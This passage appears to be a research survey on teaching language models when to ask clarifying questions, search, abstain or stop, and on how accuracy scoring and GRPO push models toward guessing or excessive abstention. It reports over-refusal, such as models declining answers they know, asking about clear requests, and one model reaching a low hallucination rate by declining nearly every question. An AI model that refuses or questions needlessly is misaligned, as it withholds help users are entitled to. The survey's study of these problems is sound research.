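Suppose instead that the user asks about the 1967 cartoon and the model is guessing at the name. Its answers vary, so its semantic entropy is high, but every simulated user gives the same reply, so the entropy of the intents is 0. The model should therefore search for this request, whereas it should ask a question for the first one. If 95% of simulated users had meant the same film in the first request, the entropy of the intents would be only 0.20, and the model could reasonably answer without asking.

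When questions were limited to 10% of examples, choosing those examples with Intent-Sim improved results twice as much as choosing them at random. Intent-Sim was the best method in four of the six combinations of model and task.

The simulated replies are limited to readings the model has learned about. A model that has learned nothing about the cartoon can't simulate a user who wants it. Intent-Sim also doesn't check whether the model could answer the original question after the user replies, so a high score may lead the model to ask for a clarification it can't use.

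### Learning from how conversations turn out

Training can account for both conditions by using what happens after the question. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues had a model ask questions of simulated users with hidden preferences. A second model that could see those preferences wrote an ideal answer for each user. The researchers kept the conversations that made the ideal answer most probable, fine-tuned the questioning model on them, and repeated the process. After two rounds, judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

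Li, Wu and Meng (2026) point out in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that this method scores whole conversations, not individual questions. If the second of three questions produced all the useful information, fine-tuning still reinforces all three equally.

Zhang, Knox and Choi changed the preference labels in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025). Annotators usually compare two replies by looking only at the conversation so far, which can favour a confident answer over a question. The researchers simulated the next turns for users with different intentions, then labelled whichever reply led to better final answers as preferred.

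Suppose six of ten users mean the 2016 film and four mean the cartoon. Answering "Scarlett Johansson" satisfies six. Asking "Which film?" satisfies all ten if the model knows both casts, so asking is better. If the model knows only the 2016 cast, asking satisfies the same six as answering directly and has no advantage. The label therefore depends on whether the model can use the reply to answer correctly. Training on these labels improved F1 by 5% over training on labels based only on the earlier conversation.

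CollabLLM (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, evaluates replies over a longer stretch of conversation. For each possible reply, a program simulates several more turns with a user and scores the resulting conversation on task success, the user's effort and how engaging the exchange is. RL fine-tuning then favours replies that lead to higher-scoring conversations, whether those replies are questions, suggestions or drafts.

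Scoring the question itself takes less simulation. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade each clarifying question for relevance, clarity and specificity, and added a reward for the correct output format. The trained agent can ask, respond or call an outside service. On MultiWOZ, a set of tasks such as booking restaurants and trains, its success rate rose from 26% to 46%, slightly above the 44% of Claude Sonnet 4. The training conversations were also based on MultiWOZ, so this result is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

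### Information gain

A more direct reward measures how much a question reduces uncertainty about what the user wants:

information gain = H(goal) − average of H(goal | reply),

where H is entropy and the average runs over the possible replies, weighted by their probability.

Suppose a customer tells an airline's agent, "Put me on a later flight." The agent considers four goals:

| | Same cabin | Upgrade |
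|---|---|---|
| Later today | 40% | 10% |
| Tomorrow | 40% | 10% |

The entropy is −(2 × 0.4 ln 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.19. The agent can ask one of two questions:

- "Today or tomorrow?" Either reply leaves an 80–20 split between the cabins, with an entropy of 0.50. The gain is 1.19 − 0.50 = 0.69.
- "Would you like to upgrade?" Either reply leaves an even split between the days, with an entropy of 0.69. The gain is 1.19 − 0.69 = 0.50.

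The agent should therefore ask about the day first. "Could you tell me more?" gains nothing if the customer simply repeats the request.

This measure counts everything the agent learns about the goal, even if it doesn't affect what the agent should do. If the later flights had no upgrades available, the second question would still score 0.50, although neither reply could change the booking.

Nobody can list every goal behind an open-ended request. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, avoid this by training on tasks with a known goal. They measure how much each exchange raises the probability of that goal, written out as L tokens:

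reward = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)].

If the average token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.46, the reward is ln(0.46/0.40) ≈ 0.14, close to the average reward after 200 training steps. Not asking gives a reward of 0, and a question that only adds distracting text can give a negative one.

They trained a small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to interrupt a separate agent with questions for the user. The agent worked on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Training used only the shop's tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the success rates were:

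| Source of questions | Shop | Airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained small model | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's grades | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's final probability | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

Grading the questions worked as well as rewarding information gain on the shop tasks but failed on the airline tasks, which the model had never seen in training. This fits with SpeakRL's success on the kind of task it trained for. Rewarding only the final probability also did badly, because it rewards questions even when the goal is already obvious.

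Misunderstandings caused few of this agent's failures. When Deng and colleagues gave it the full goal at the start, it still succeeded on only 20% of shop tasks and 16% of airline tasks. The trained questioner helped stronger agents more. Over five agents, it raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. Most of that gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, but there were only 50 of these tasks, so a single one changes an agent's success rate by two points.

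More questions did not always help. In a test that forced the small model to use its question budget, success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell as the budget grew. Deng and colleagues suggest that too many questions fill the conversation with irrelevant text and distract the agent.

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) needs no known goal because it measures disagreement between models. Five language models answer the same request, and the system computes the semantic entropy of their answers. It then writes three possible questions, simulates a reply to each, has the five models answer again and keeps the question that reduces the entropy most. An eight-billion-parameter model is trained on these examples, so it needs only one pass for a real request.

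A request counts as uncertain if the entropy of its answers is at least 0.45. With five answers, a four-to-one split gives 0.50, so a different answer from one model is enough to reach the threshold. That model may have made a mistake, so CLAIM also has a model judge whether the request lacks information, and another resolve any conflict between that judgment and the entropy result.

These checks helped the model decide when to ask. On CLAMBER, a general test of clarification, the share of correct decisions about whether to ask rose from 48.6% with labels from disagreement alone to 62.0% with the combined labels, and RL fine-tuning raised it to 65.2%. Information gain mainly improved the choice of question. On another test set, training without it reduced the share of questions about the right missing detail from 55% to 43%.

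### Separating when to ask from what to ask

A reward for good questions has no effect on a model that never asks any. In CIGAsk, Li, Wu and Meng therefore combine three rewards:

reward = F1 of the answer + 0.3 × information gain of each question + bonus.

Information gain here means the log-probability of the correct answer with the user's reply in the conversation, minus its log-probability with the reply removed. The bonus is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, 0 for answering a clear request directly, and −0.3 for either asking about a clear request or answering an ambiguous one without asking.

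The main test, PACIFIC, contains questions about financial tables. In one example, a user asked for an "operating loss carryforward", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model combined the figures incorrectly. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, then gave the correct figure for 2019.

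Removing parts of the reward shows what each one does in a seven-billion-parameter model:

| Training | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| RL with the answer reward | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer reward and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer reward and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

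The bonus mostly determines how often the model asks, while information gain makes the questions more useful. The full version still asks too often. Only 16% of requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests the model would ask for clarification on 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones, making about three in five of its questions unnecessary.

This depends heavily on the starting model. After the same training, Gemma-2-9B asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests but only 3.1% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774. Only about one question in six would then be unnecessary.

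CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model to measure information gain. When Li, Wu and Meng let the model under training score its own questions, F1 fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. They suggest the score drifts as the model changes, so the same question gets a different reward later in training.

The bonus requires each request to be labeled as ambiguous or unambiguous. People assign these labels, which stay the same for every model, even though a model may be unable to answer a request under some interpretations.

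### Asking the user or checking the world

The methods so far mainly teach a model to ask users, but a model can often find the missing information itself. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 points in τ-bench conversations where the agent lacked or needed to confirm something. In 89.1% of them, it could find the information in customer records, company rules, calculations or the earlier conversation. The other 10.9% depended on the user's intentions or preferences. In 645 cases, the agent asked the user for something it could have looked up. These shares describe customer service with well-stocked databases. In open-ended conversation, users probably hold more of the missing information.

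Their system, PROUR, chooses between acting, asking the user and checking the world. At each step, a model proposes five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the probability of each possible next action under each interpretation. PROUR then computes two quantities:

world uncertainty = average entropy of the actions within each interpretation,

goal uncertainty = entropy of the actions averaged over all interpretations − world uncertainty.

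Goal uncertainty is high when different interpretations call for different actions. World uncertainty is high when the right action remains unclear even with the goal fixed. The following table simplifies this to two interpretations and two possible actions:

| Probability of the first action under each interpretation | Goal uncertainty | World uncertainty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.69 | 0 | Ask the user |
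| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.69 | Check the world |
| 90% and 10% | 0.37 | 0.33 | Ask the user first |
| 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 | Act |

In the flight example, the first row applies to a customer whose "later" could mean tonight or tomorrow. The second applies to a customer who has chosen tonight's flight but whose ticket may not allow changes. When both uncertainties are high, the agent asks first, because what it needs to look up may depend on the customer's goal. The thresholds are 0.25 for uncertainty about the goal and 0.20 for uncertainty about the world.

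This avoids the problem with the upgrade question. If two interpretations lead to the same action, the difference between them does not add to goal uncertainty, so the agent has no reason to ask about it.

Only the part that writes the questions is trained, using Deng and colleagues' information-gain reward. The reward measures how much a question to the user changes the probability of the true goal, or how much a check changes the probability of the correct next action. The two thresholds, which the researchers set using 240 labelled decisions, determine the choice between asking and checking.

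| Agent: Qwen3-8B | Shop | Airline | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Can ask but not check | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Can check but not ask | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| A prompted model chooses | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

The agent alone can still use its ordinary tools, and the other rows add separate questions or checks. Most of the improvement came from adding questions, while choosing between questions and checks added another 3 points. Those 3 points amount to about three shop tasks and two airline tasks, so they are fairly weak evidence by themselves. But PROUR also improved stronger agents, raising DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 37.1% to 48.2%. It was also much better than the prompted model at recognising which kind of information was missing. On airline decisions,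 its F1 for this choice, averaged over the three actions, was 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the prompted model.

The estimate takes about 30 model calls at every step. Limiting the agent to 16 estimates per task cut the average time from 697 to 559 seconds and slightly increased the success rate, to 29.4%. The thresholds also have to fit the model. With GLM-4-32B as the agent, the success rate was 33.3% using Qwen3-8B's thresholds and 37.0% using GLM-4-32B's own.

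### Deciding what to do with the text

After a search, the model has to decide whether the text is any use. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *UniKnow*, divide the possibilities into four cases and set a correct response for each:

| | Text contains an answer | Text is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Use the text, even if it contradicts the model | Answer from parametric knowledge |
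| Model doesn't know | Use the text | Say "unknown" |

A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly at least seven times in ten without being given any text, and as unknown if it never does. The researchers paired each of 1,000 questions, half of them known, with four texts: the original passage, an altered version with a different answer, a random passage, and a search result that looked relevant but lacked the answer. They then fine-tuned models on the correct responses.

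Models trained this way did best on average across the four cases. They abstained more often when neither source had the answer. But when the text was irrelevant, they also withheld more answers they knew. Zhou and colleagues found the same over-refusal with irrelevant documents.

The choice of training texts strongly affected how often the model abstained. On trivia questions, the fully trained Llama 3 8B answered 69% correctly, abstained on 18% and got 12% wrong. When Kim and colleagues removed the altered passages and misleading search results from training, it answered 68% correctly, abstained on only 2% and got 29% wrong. Training on random passages alone hardly taught it to abstain, perhaps because they are too obviously irrelevant.

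Kim and colleagues assume that retrieved text is true whenever it contains an answer. A model that follows this rule will repeat a false document even when it would have answered correctly without it, so the method depends on a reliable search engine. The model also does not decide whether to search, because the text is already in its prompt.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent that can keep asking or searching has to decide when it has enough information. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu et al., 2025) trains a model to make only this decision, using pairs of nearly identical conversations.

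In their medical test, GPT-4o simulated doctors and patients. The researchers looked for points where one question and its reply raised a separate model's chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50%, and taught the model being trained to stop there. They then replaced that last exchange with a less useful one, which left the chance of a correct diagnosis below 30%, and taught the model to continue. Because the two conversations differ only in the last exchange, the model can't learn to stop just because a conversation is long.

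Ordinary supervised fine-tuning taught the model to decide when to stop asking questions based on the conversation's length. In three example conversations, it became more likely to stop as the conversation grew, whatever the patient had said, while the model trained on pairs stopped when useful information arrived. The model trained on pairs also made more correct diagnoses than a fixed rule that always stopped after that model's average number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were absent from training, and there the untrained model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the fixed rule.

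CaRT also has the model write out its reasons before deciding, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. On 102 conversations, the model trained on pairs without reasons made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the full version. A probe on the activations scored higher for the full version (77% against 65%), but that comparison used only about 30 test conversations.

The model doesn't choose the next question. If the questioner has only useless questions left, stopping early can look sensible, even though a better question might have settled the diagnosis.

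### Which actions the systems cover

| System | Answer or act | Search or check | Ask | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-Sim | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CIGAsk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SpeakRL | Yes | Calls outside services | Yes | No |
| PROUR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| UniKnow | Yes | Receives text but doesn't choose to search | No | Yes |
| CaRT | Yes | No | Decides whether another model keeps asking | No |

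None of these systems covers all four actions. Nor does the answer-counting policy of Tang and colleagues, which leaves out searching.

Adding the missing action takes more than joining two systems. If PROUR's check finds nothing, world uncertainty stays high and its rule calls for another check. To abstain, it would need to detect when more checks are unlikely to help, which is closer to what CaRT learns. A test of the combined system would also need some requests for which each of the four actions is best, and a penalty for each kind of mistake. Otherwise, a system could score well while hardly ever using one of the actions.

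### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all of this training relies on language models to simulate users. The simulated users answer readily and have precisely defined goals. CIGAsk's simulated user, for example, is given the full intention behind the request and always replies, in fewer than 20 words. Real users may misunderstand the question, answer only part of it, change their minds or leave.

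A model can also earn a high reward with generic questions if the simulator reveals the goal in response to any question. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulator that gives details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

Errors in the simulated replies can do even more damage. Li, Wu and Meng trained CIGAsk with three different models playing the user. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, with F1 scores of 0.795 and 0.783. With Qwen2.5-3B, F1 fell to 0.677, and the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. The researchers checked eight of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, and only one matched the user's intention. In one case the user wanted the change from the first quarter to the second, but the simulator replied "Fiscal Year 2019". The test shows that unreliable replies can teach a model to ask less often, though real users are unlikely to be wrong about their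 own wishes as often as this simulator was.

The rewards also include little or no penalty for taking up the user's time. Deng and colleagues' reward does not penalise questions, and on an ambiguous request CIGAsk earns its bonus whether it asks once or three times. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) criticises earlier work for overlooking the long, frustrating conversations that clarification can cause. In the *Jungle Book* example, with a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, asking is better than abstaining only if the penalty for interrupting the user is less than 0.8 points. Simulated users can't show whether real people would set that penalty above or below 0.8.

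Offering choices can make a question easier to answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) suggests showing the user several interpretations, with possible answers, and asking them to select one. In the snake example, the model could name both actors and their respective films, so the user would have the answer without replying. This works less well when there are many interpretations or when the agent has to act on one of them, such as by booking a flight.

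Few of these studies involved people. Yang, Zhao and Dou had three experts and a group of general users compare CLAIM's replies with those of other models, on 100 examples per comparison. CLAIM won more often than it lost against most of them, although many judgments against larger models were ties. But the judges read the questions without having to answer them or wait for the final result.

CollabLLM has stronger evidence, from a study in which 201 people wrote documents with a model's help. CollabLLM increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%, so training with simulated users can benefit real ones, at least for writing. But the clarifying questions may account for only part of the improvement, because the study compared whole conversations and CollabLLM also learns to make suggestions and share drafts.

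## Why does training on correct answers make models guess?

Models need special training to abstain or ask partly because their ordinary training encourages them to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain why in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026; first version 2025). Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text, unavoidably leaves it with errors about some facts. Developers then improve and select models by how many questions they answer correctly, and a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know" on that measure.

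### Facts without a pattern

A model can learn spelling from regularities in its training text, but nothing in the text lets it work out a stranger's birthday. To turn this into a bound, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging whether a statement is valid. In their judging task, half of the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if it calls a statement valid whenever it gives the statement a high enough probability. They prove that

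error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid replies / possible errors) − δ.

The last two terms are usually small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The term δ is the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and their probability in the real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities it gives those statements up or down.

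For a birthday that never appeared in training, judging is no better than tossing a coin. The error rate in judging is 50%, and doubling it gives 100%, so a model that states such a birthday will almost always be wrong. What remains is to estimate how many of these unseen facts there are. An old statistical result, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses the share of facts that appear exactly once. If much of a sample consists of facts that have turned up only once, many more have probably not turned up yet. The bound therefore becomes, roughly,

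hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts that appear exactly once.

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples and δ at zero, the full formula gives a minimum of 19%.

The facts seen once serve only to estimate the number of unseen facts, and the model may recall them correctly. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that memorises all its training data and errs only on unseen facts. In the birthday example, its error rate would be at most about 20%, so the bound could not be much higher.

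Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the bound already allows for them. But the bound applies only to a model that reproduces the statistics of its training text. Later training can bring errors below it, since a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes none. The bound also doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although most real publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from a poor model, like one that miscounts the letters in a word because it reads tokens instead of letters.

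### A guess never scores less than silence

Later training could teach the model to abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, but the usual scoring doesn't reward this. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, so L = 0 in Chow's rule. An answer with a chance p of being right therefore earns p points on average. Some possible answer always has a chance above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice.

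Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10, less than the 5 or 6 given to a fair reply containing hallucinations.

Two OpenAI models show how this can distort a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first unchanged and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would count.

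| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. The instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's abstentions by about 62 percentage points, adding 6 points of right answers and 56 of wrong ones. Its guesses would therefore have been right only about one time in ten, so it had been abstaining on questions it would mostly have got wrong.

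### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each benchmark question, which they call an open rubric. The question might end with a note that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. An equivalent version gives 75% credit for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. In both, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The same questions can then test both knowledge and caution. When unsure, a good model should guess if a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining, and hold back if it scores worse.

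They tried this on SimpleQA with four frontier models, each with and without a simple check against hallucination. In the check, the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Stated penalty of 0 | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
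| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy by 10 points, so a developer who goes by accuracy would leave the check out. With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, however, the check never abstained and instead picked the better of the two answers.

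At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. In all but one case, these models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Wang and colleagues' ten models, which were given different questions, barely reacted to the penalty.

Open rubrics make tests less realistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a model that handles a stated penalty well may still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question. Scoring every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also has no category for a useful hedge such as "I would guess 1912". The experiment shows which scores would favour a developer who adopts the check, but it would take evidence from training to show that accuracy scores made these models guess in the first place.

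### What training does to abstention

RL fine-tuning with a right-or-wrong reward should discourage abstention directly. Suppose a model gives eight replies to a question, of which one is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions. Only the right answer earns a reward. Under GRPO, its advantage is +2.65 and every other reply's is −0.38. Each abstention is discouraged as much as each wrong answer, but answering is encouraged overall because the five answers' advantages sum to +1.13, while the three abstentions' sum to −1.13. If none of the eight replies is right, every advantage is zero, so the reward does not move the model back towards abstaining even on questions it cannot answer.

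OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contains the best-known early sign that post-training can damage calibration. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the model's calibration error was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. This only weakly supports the argument that training on correct answers makes models guess, because GPT-4's post-training relied largely on human preferences, and Kadavath and colleagues had largely corrected similar miscalibration by adjusting the temperature.

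*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) provides more direct evidence that standard RL fine-tuning could cut a model's refusal rate by more than 80%. When unanswerable mathematics problems made up a tenth of the training data, with refusal as the correct reply, models regained much of their tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement also carried over to factual questions. So RL doesn't have to destroy abstention, but a model gets no practice at abstaining when every training question has an answer.

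*AbstentionBench* found the same tendency in finished models. Across its 20 datasets, fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects these models train on most. A carefully written system prompt restored some of it. But finished models differ in more than their reward, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

In *ECHOSPEC*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) ran a cleaner test by following one model through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Search-R1 recipe, which rewards only a correct final answer, and used a prompt that allowed the model to abstain. They measured abstention on questions that need several linked facts, after removing the passages containing the answers from a copy of Wikipedia. Before training, the model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, this fell to between 3%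 and 14% in three separate runs.

The 47% is less impressive than it looks. Every model that Yang, Zeng and Li tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Much of the abstention that training removed was therefore over-refusal. The test also treats abstaining as the only correct reply when the evidence is missing, even if the model can answer correctly from its weights.

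On seven ordinary question sets, training raised the share of all questions the model got right from 28.8% to 36.5%. Accuracy among the questions it answered fell from 41.1% to 37.2%, because it now answered nearly everything. These averages imply that wrong answers rose from roughly 41% of all questions to 62%. Training therefore improved the model's score when errors carried no penalty, but made the score considerably worse with L = 1.

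The released version of Search-R1 lost less of its tendency to abstain. When the prompt allowed abstaining, it still abstained on 36.6% of the questions with missing evidence. Its developers had trained it with a prompt that didn't mention abstaining, so it may have rarely abstained during training, which would have left few abstentions for the reward to discourage.

### Search agents that stop too soon

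A reward for the final answer also affects how long an agent searches. In real search results, one claim is copied across many pages while the original source appears once. Yang, Zeng and Li imitated this by adding paraphrased copies ("echoes") of a false claim to the Wikipedia collection, leaving the passage with the correct answer in place. They then counted how many previously correct answers switched to the false one.

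With a single echo, models switched on 29% to 48% of the questions they had answered correctly. With eight echoes, they switched on 58% to 66%. Qwen2.5-32B was no safer than the 7B version, switching on 63% compared with 61%. Search-R1 switched most often at every number of echoes, four to five percentage points more than the 7B model it was built from.

The agents went wrong mainly by stopping their searches before they had weighed any evidence against the echoes. Search-R1 made 2.49 searches per question on the clean collection and about 1.9 with eight echoes, whether the repeated claim was true or false. It stopped as soon as a page stated an answer. In three versions of the 7B model, the share of attempts that reached the original passage fell from 53–72% with one echo to 20–31% with eight. When agents found that passage, they followed the eight echoes 25–34% of the time, compared with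 70–85% when they didn't. Some of that difference may arise because the passage is easier to find for easier questions, but the fall in the number of searches also suggests that stopping early was a problem.

Even when the researchers forced Search-R1 to keep searching for at least three turns, it still followed the echoes on 55.5% of the questions. An agent that has accepted an answer tends to search for that answer again instead of looking up the intermediate fact that leads to the original source.

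### When training discards the size of the penalty

Subtracting points for wrong answers is the obvious way to discourage guessing, but GRPO can undo the penalty's effect. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of sampled answers, which removes information about how much those rewards differed.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used RL to train models to predict the probability of partly random outcomes, such as the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the models overconfident, while two other RL methods left them well calibrated. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation fixed the overconfidence.

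Suppose an experiment succeeds 80% of the time, and a model makes two predictions of the chance of success, 75% and 85%. The reward is minus the squared error. The higher prediction scores 0.04 more when the experiment succeeds, and the lower one scores 0.16 more when it fails. Since 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.2 × 0.16, these differences cancel on average and the predictions stay centred on 80%. But if training subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, the better prediction always gets +1 and the other −1. The higher prediction then gets +1 80% of the time and −1 only 20% of the time, so training pushes the stated probability up towards 100%.

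Yang, Zeng and Li prove a similar result for abstention. If a group of G attempts contains k abstentions and no right answers, the advantages are

√((G − k) / k) for each abstention and −√(k / (G − k)) for each wrong answer.

Neither expression contains the penalty, so in a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether a wrong answer loses 0.1 points or 10. The penalty still matters in groups that include a right answer, but hard questions produce few such groups. At a penalty of 0.1, a model should answer whenever it is more than 9% sure. Yet within 50 steps, standard GRPO drove abstention to between 61% and 79% on questions that had answers. The model became far too cautious because of the same division that made Bereket and Leskovec's models too confident.

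Their own method, EchoSpec, keeps the group average but drops the division. It first fine-tunes the model on 3,582 example searches. In 940 of them, the search gets past false echoes to the original source. Another 1,724 use the unaltered collection, and 246 end in abstention because the source is missing. A larger model wrote all the examples with the help of a hint naming the relevant articles, which the researchers then removed. RL fine-tuning follows, on collections with echoes, edited passages or missing evidence. The reward is

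- 1 for a right answer backed by the original passage, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing
- 0.25 for a right answer without that passage
- 0 for abstaining when the evidence exists
- −0.1 for anything else.

A separate bonus for finding relevant passages encourages searching without favouring either an answer or an abstention, because the model earns it whatever its final reply is.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Follows eight echoes | Abstains when evidence is missing | Right among answered | Right among all |
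|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 49.2% | 41.1% | 28.8% |
| Reward for right answers only | 67.7% | 1.4% | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Penalty, but no example searches | 69.4% | 32.5% | 42.4% | 33.8% |
| EchoSpec | 28.9% | 37.6% | 47.1% | 34.9% |

The last two columns are averages over the seven ordinary question sets. The third row shows that a penalty restores much of the abstention but doesn't help with the echoes. The model seldom searches past them, so RL has little good behaviour to reinforce. The example searches supplied that behaviour. When the researchers kept the examples but dropped the penalty for wrong answers, abstention on questions with missing evidence fell to 20.6% in a single run.

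EchoSpec abstained on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was intact, only 10 points less than when the evidence was missing. With Llama-3.1-8B the gap was much wider, with abstention at 25.0% when the evidence was intact and 52.5% when it was missing. On the ordinary question sets, EchoSpec's abstentions were reasonably well targeted, since Search-R1 got only 22% of those questions right, compared with 44% of the others. EchoSpec was also less robust to echoes written by another model, following 39% of them, compared with 19% of those written by the model that had produced its training echoes.

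### Where deployed models stand

All of these training experiments used small open models. For the models people use, the best current comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models, and it publishes three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly.
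- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which includes partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to L = 1.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. The other figures in this table are calculated from the published ones and are approximate.

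| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher if wrong answers carry no penalty, and Carbon scores higher once the penalty exceeds about half a point. If Fable 5.1 still answered the same questions at a penalty of L = 3, it would barely beat a model that always abstains. Carbon's score shows that a frontier model can answer many questions correctly and still decline most of the ones it would get wrong, so current training doesn't have to produce guessing.

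The bottom row shows why the hallucination rate means little by itself. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. A model with only a billion parameters can hold few obscure facts, and this one was not among the leaders in accuracy or net score, so it almost certainly achieved that rate by declining nearly every question. The rate doesn't reveal over-refusal, because each question a model needlessly declines lowers the rate.

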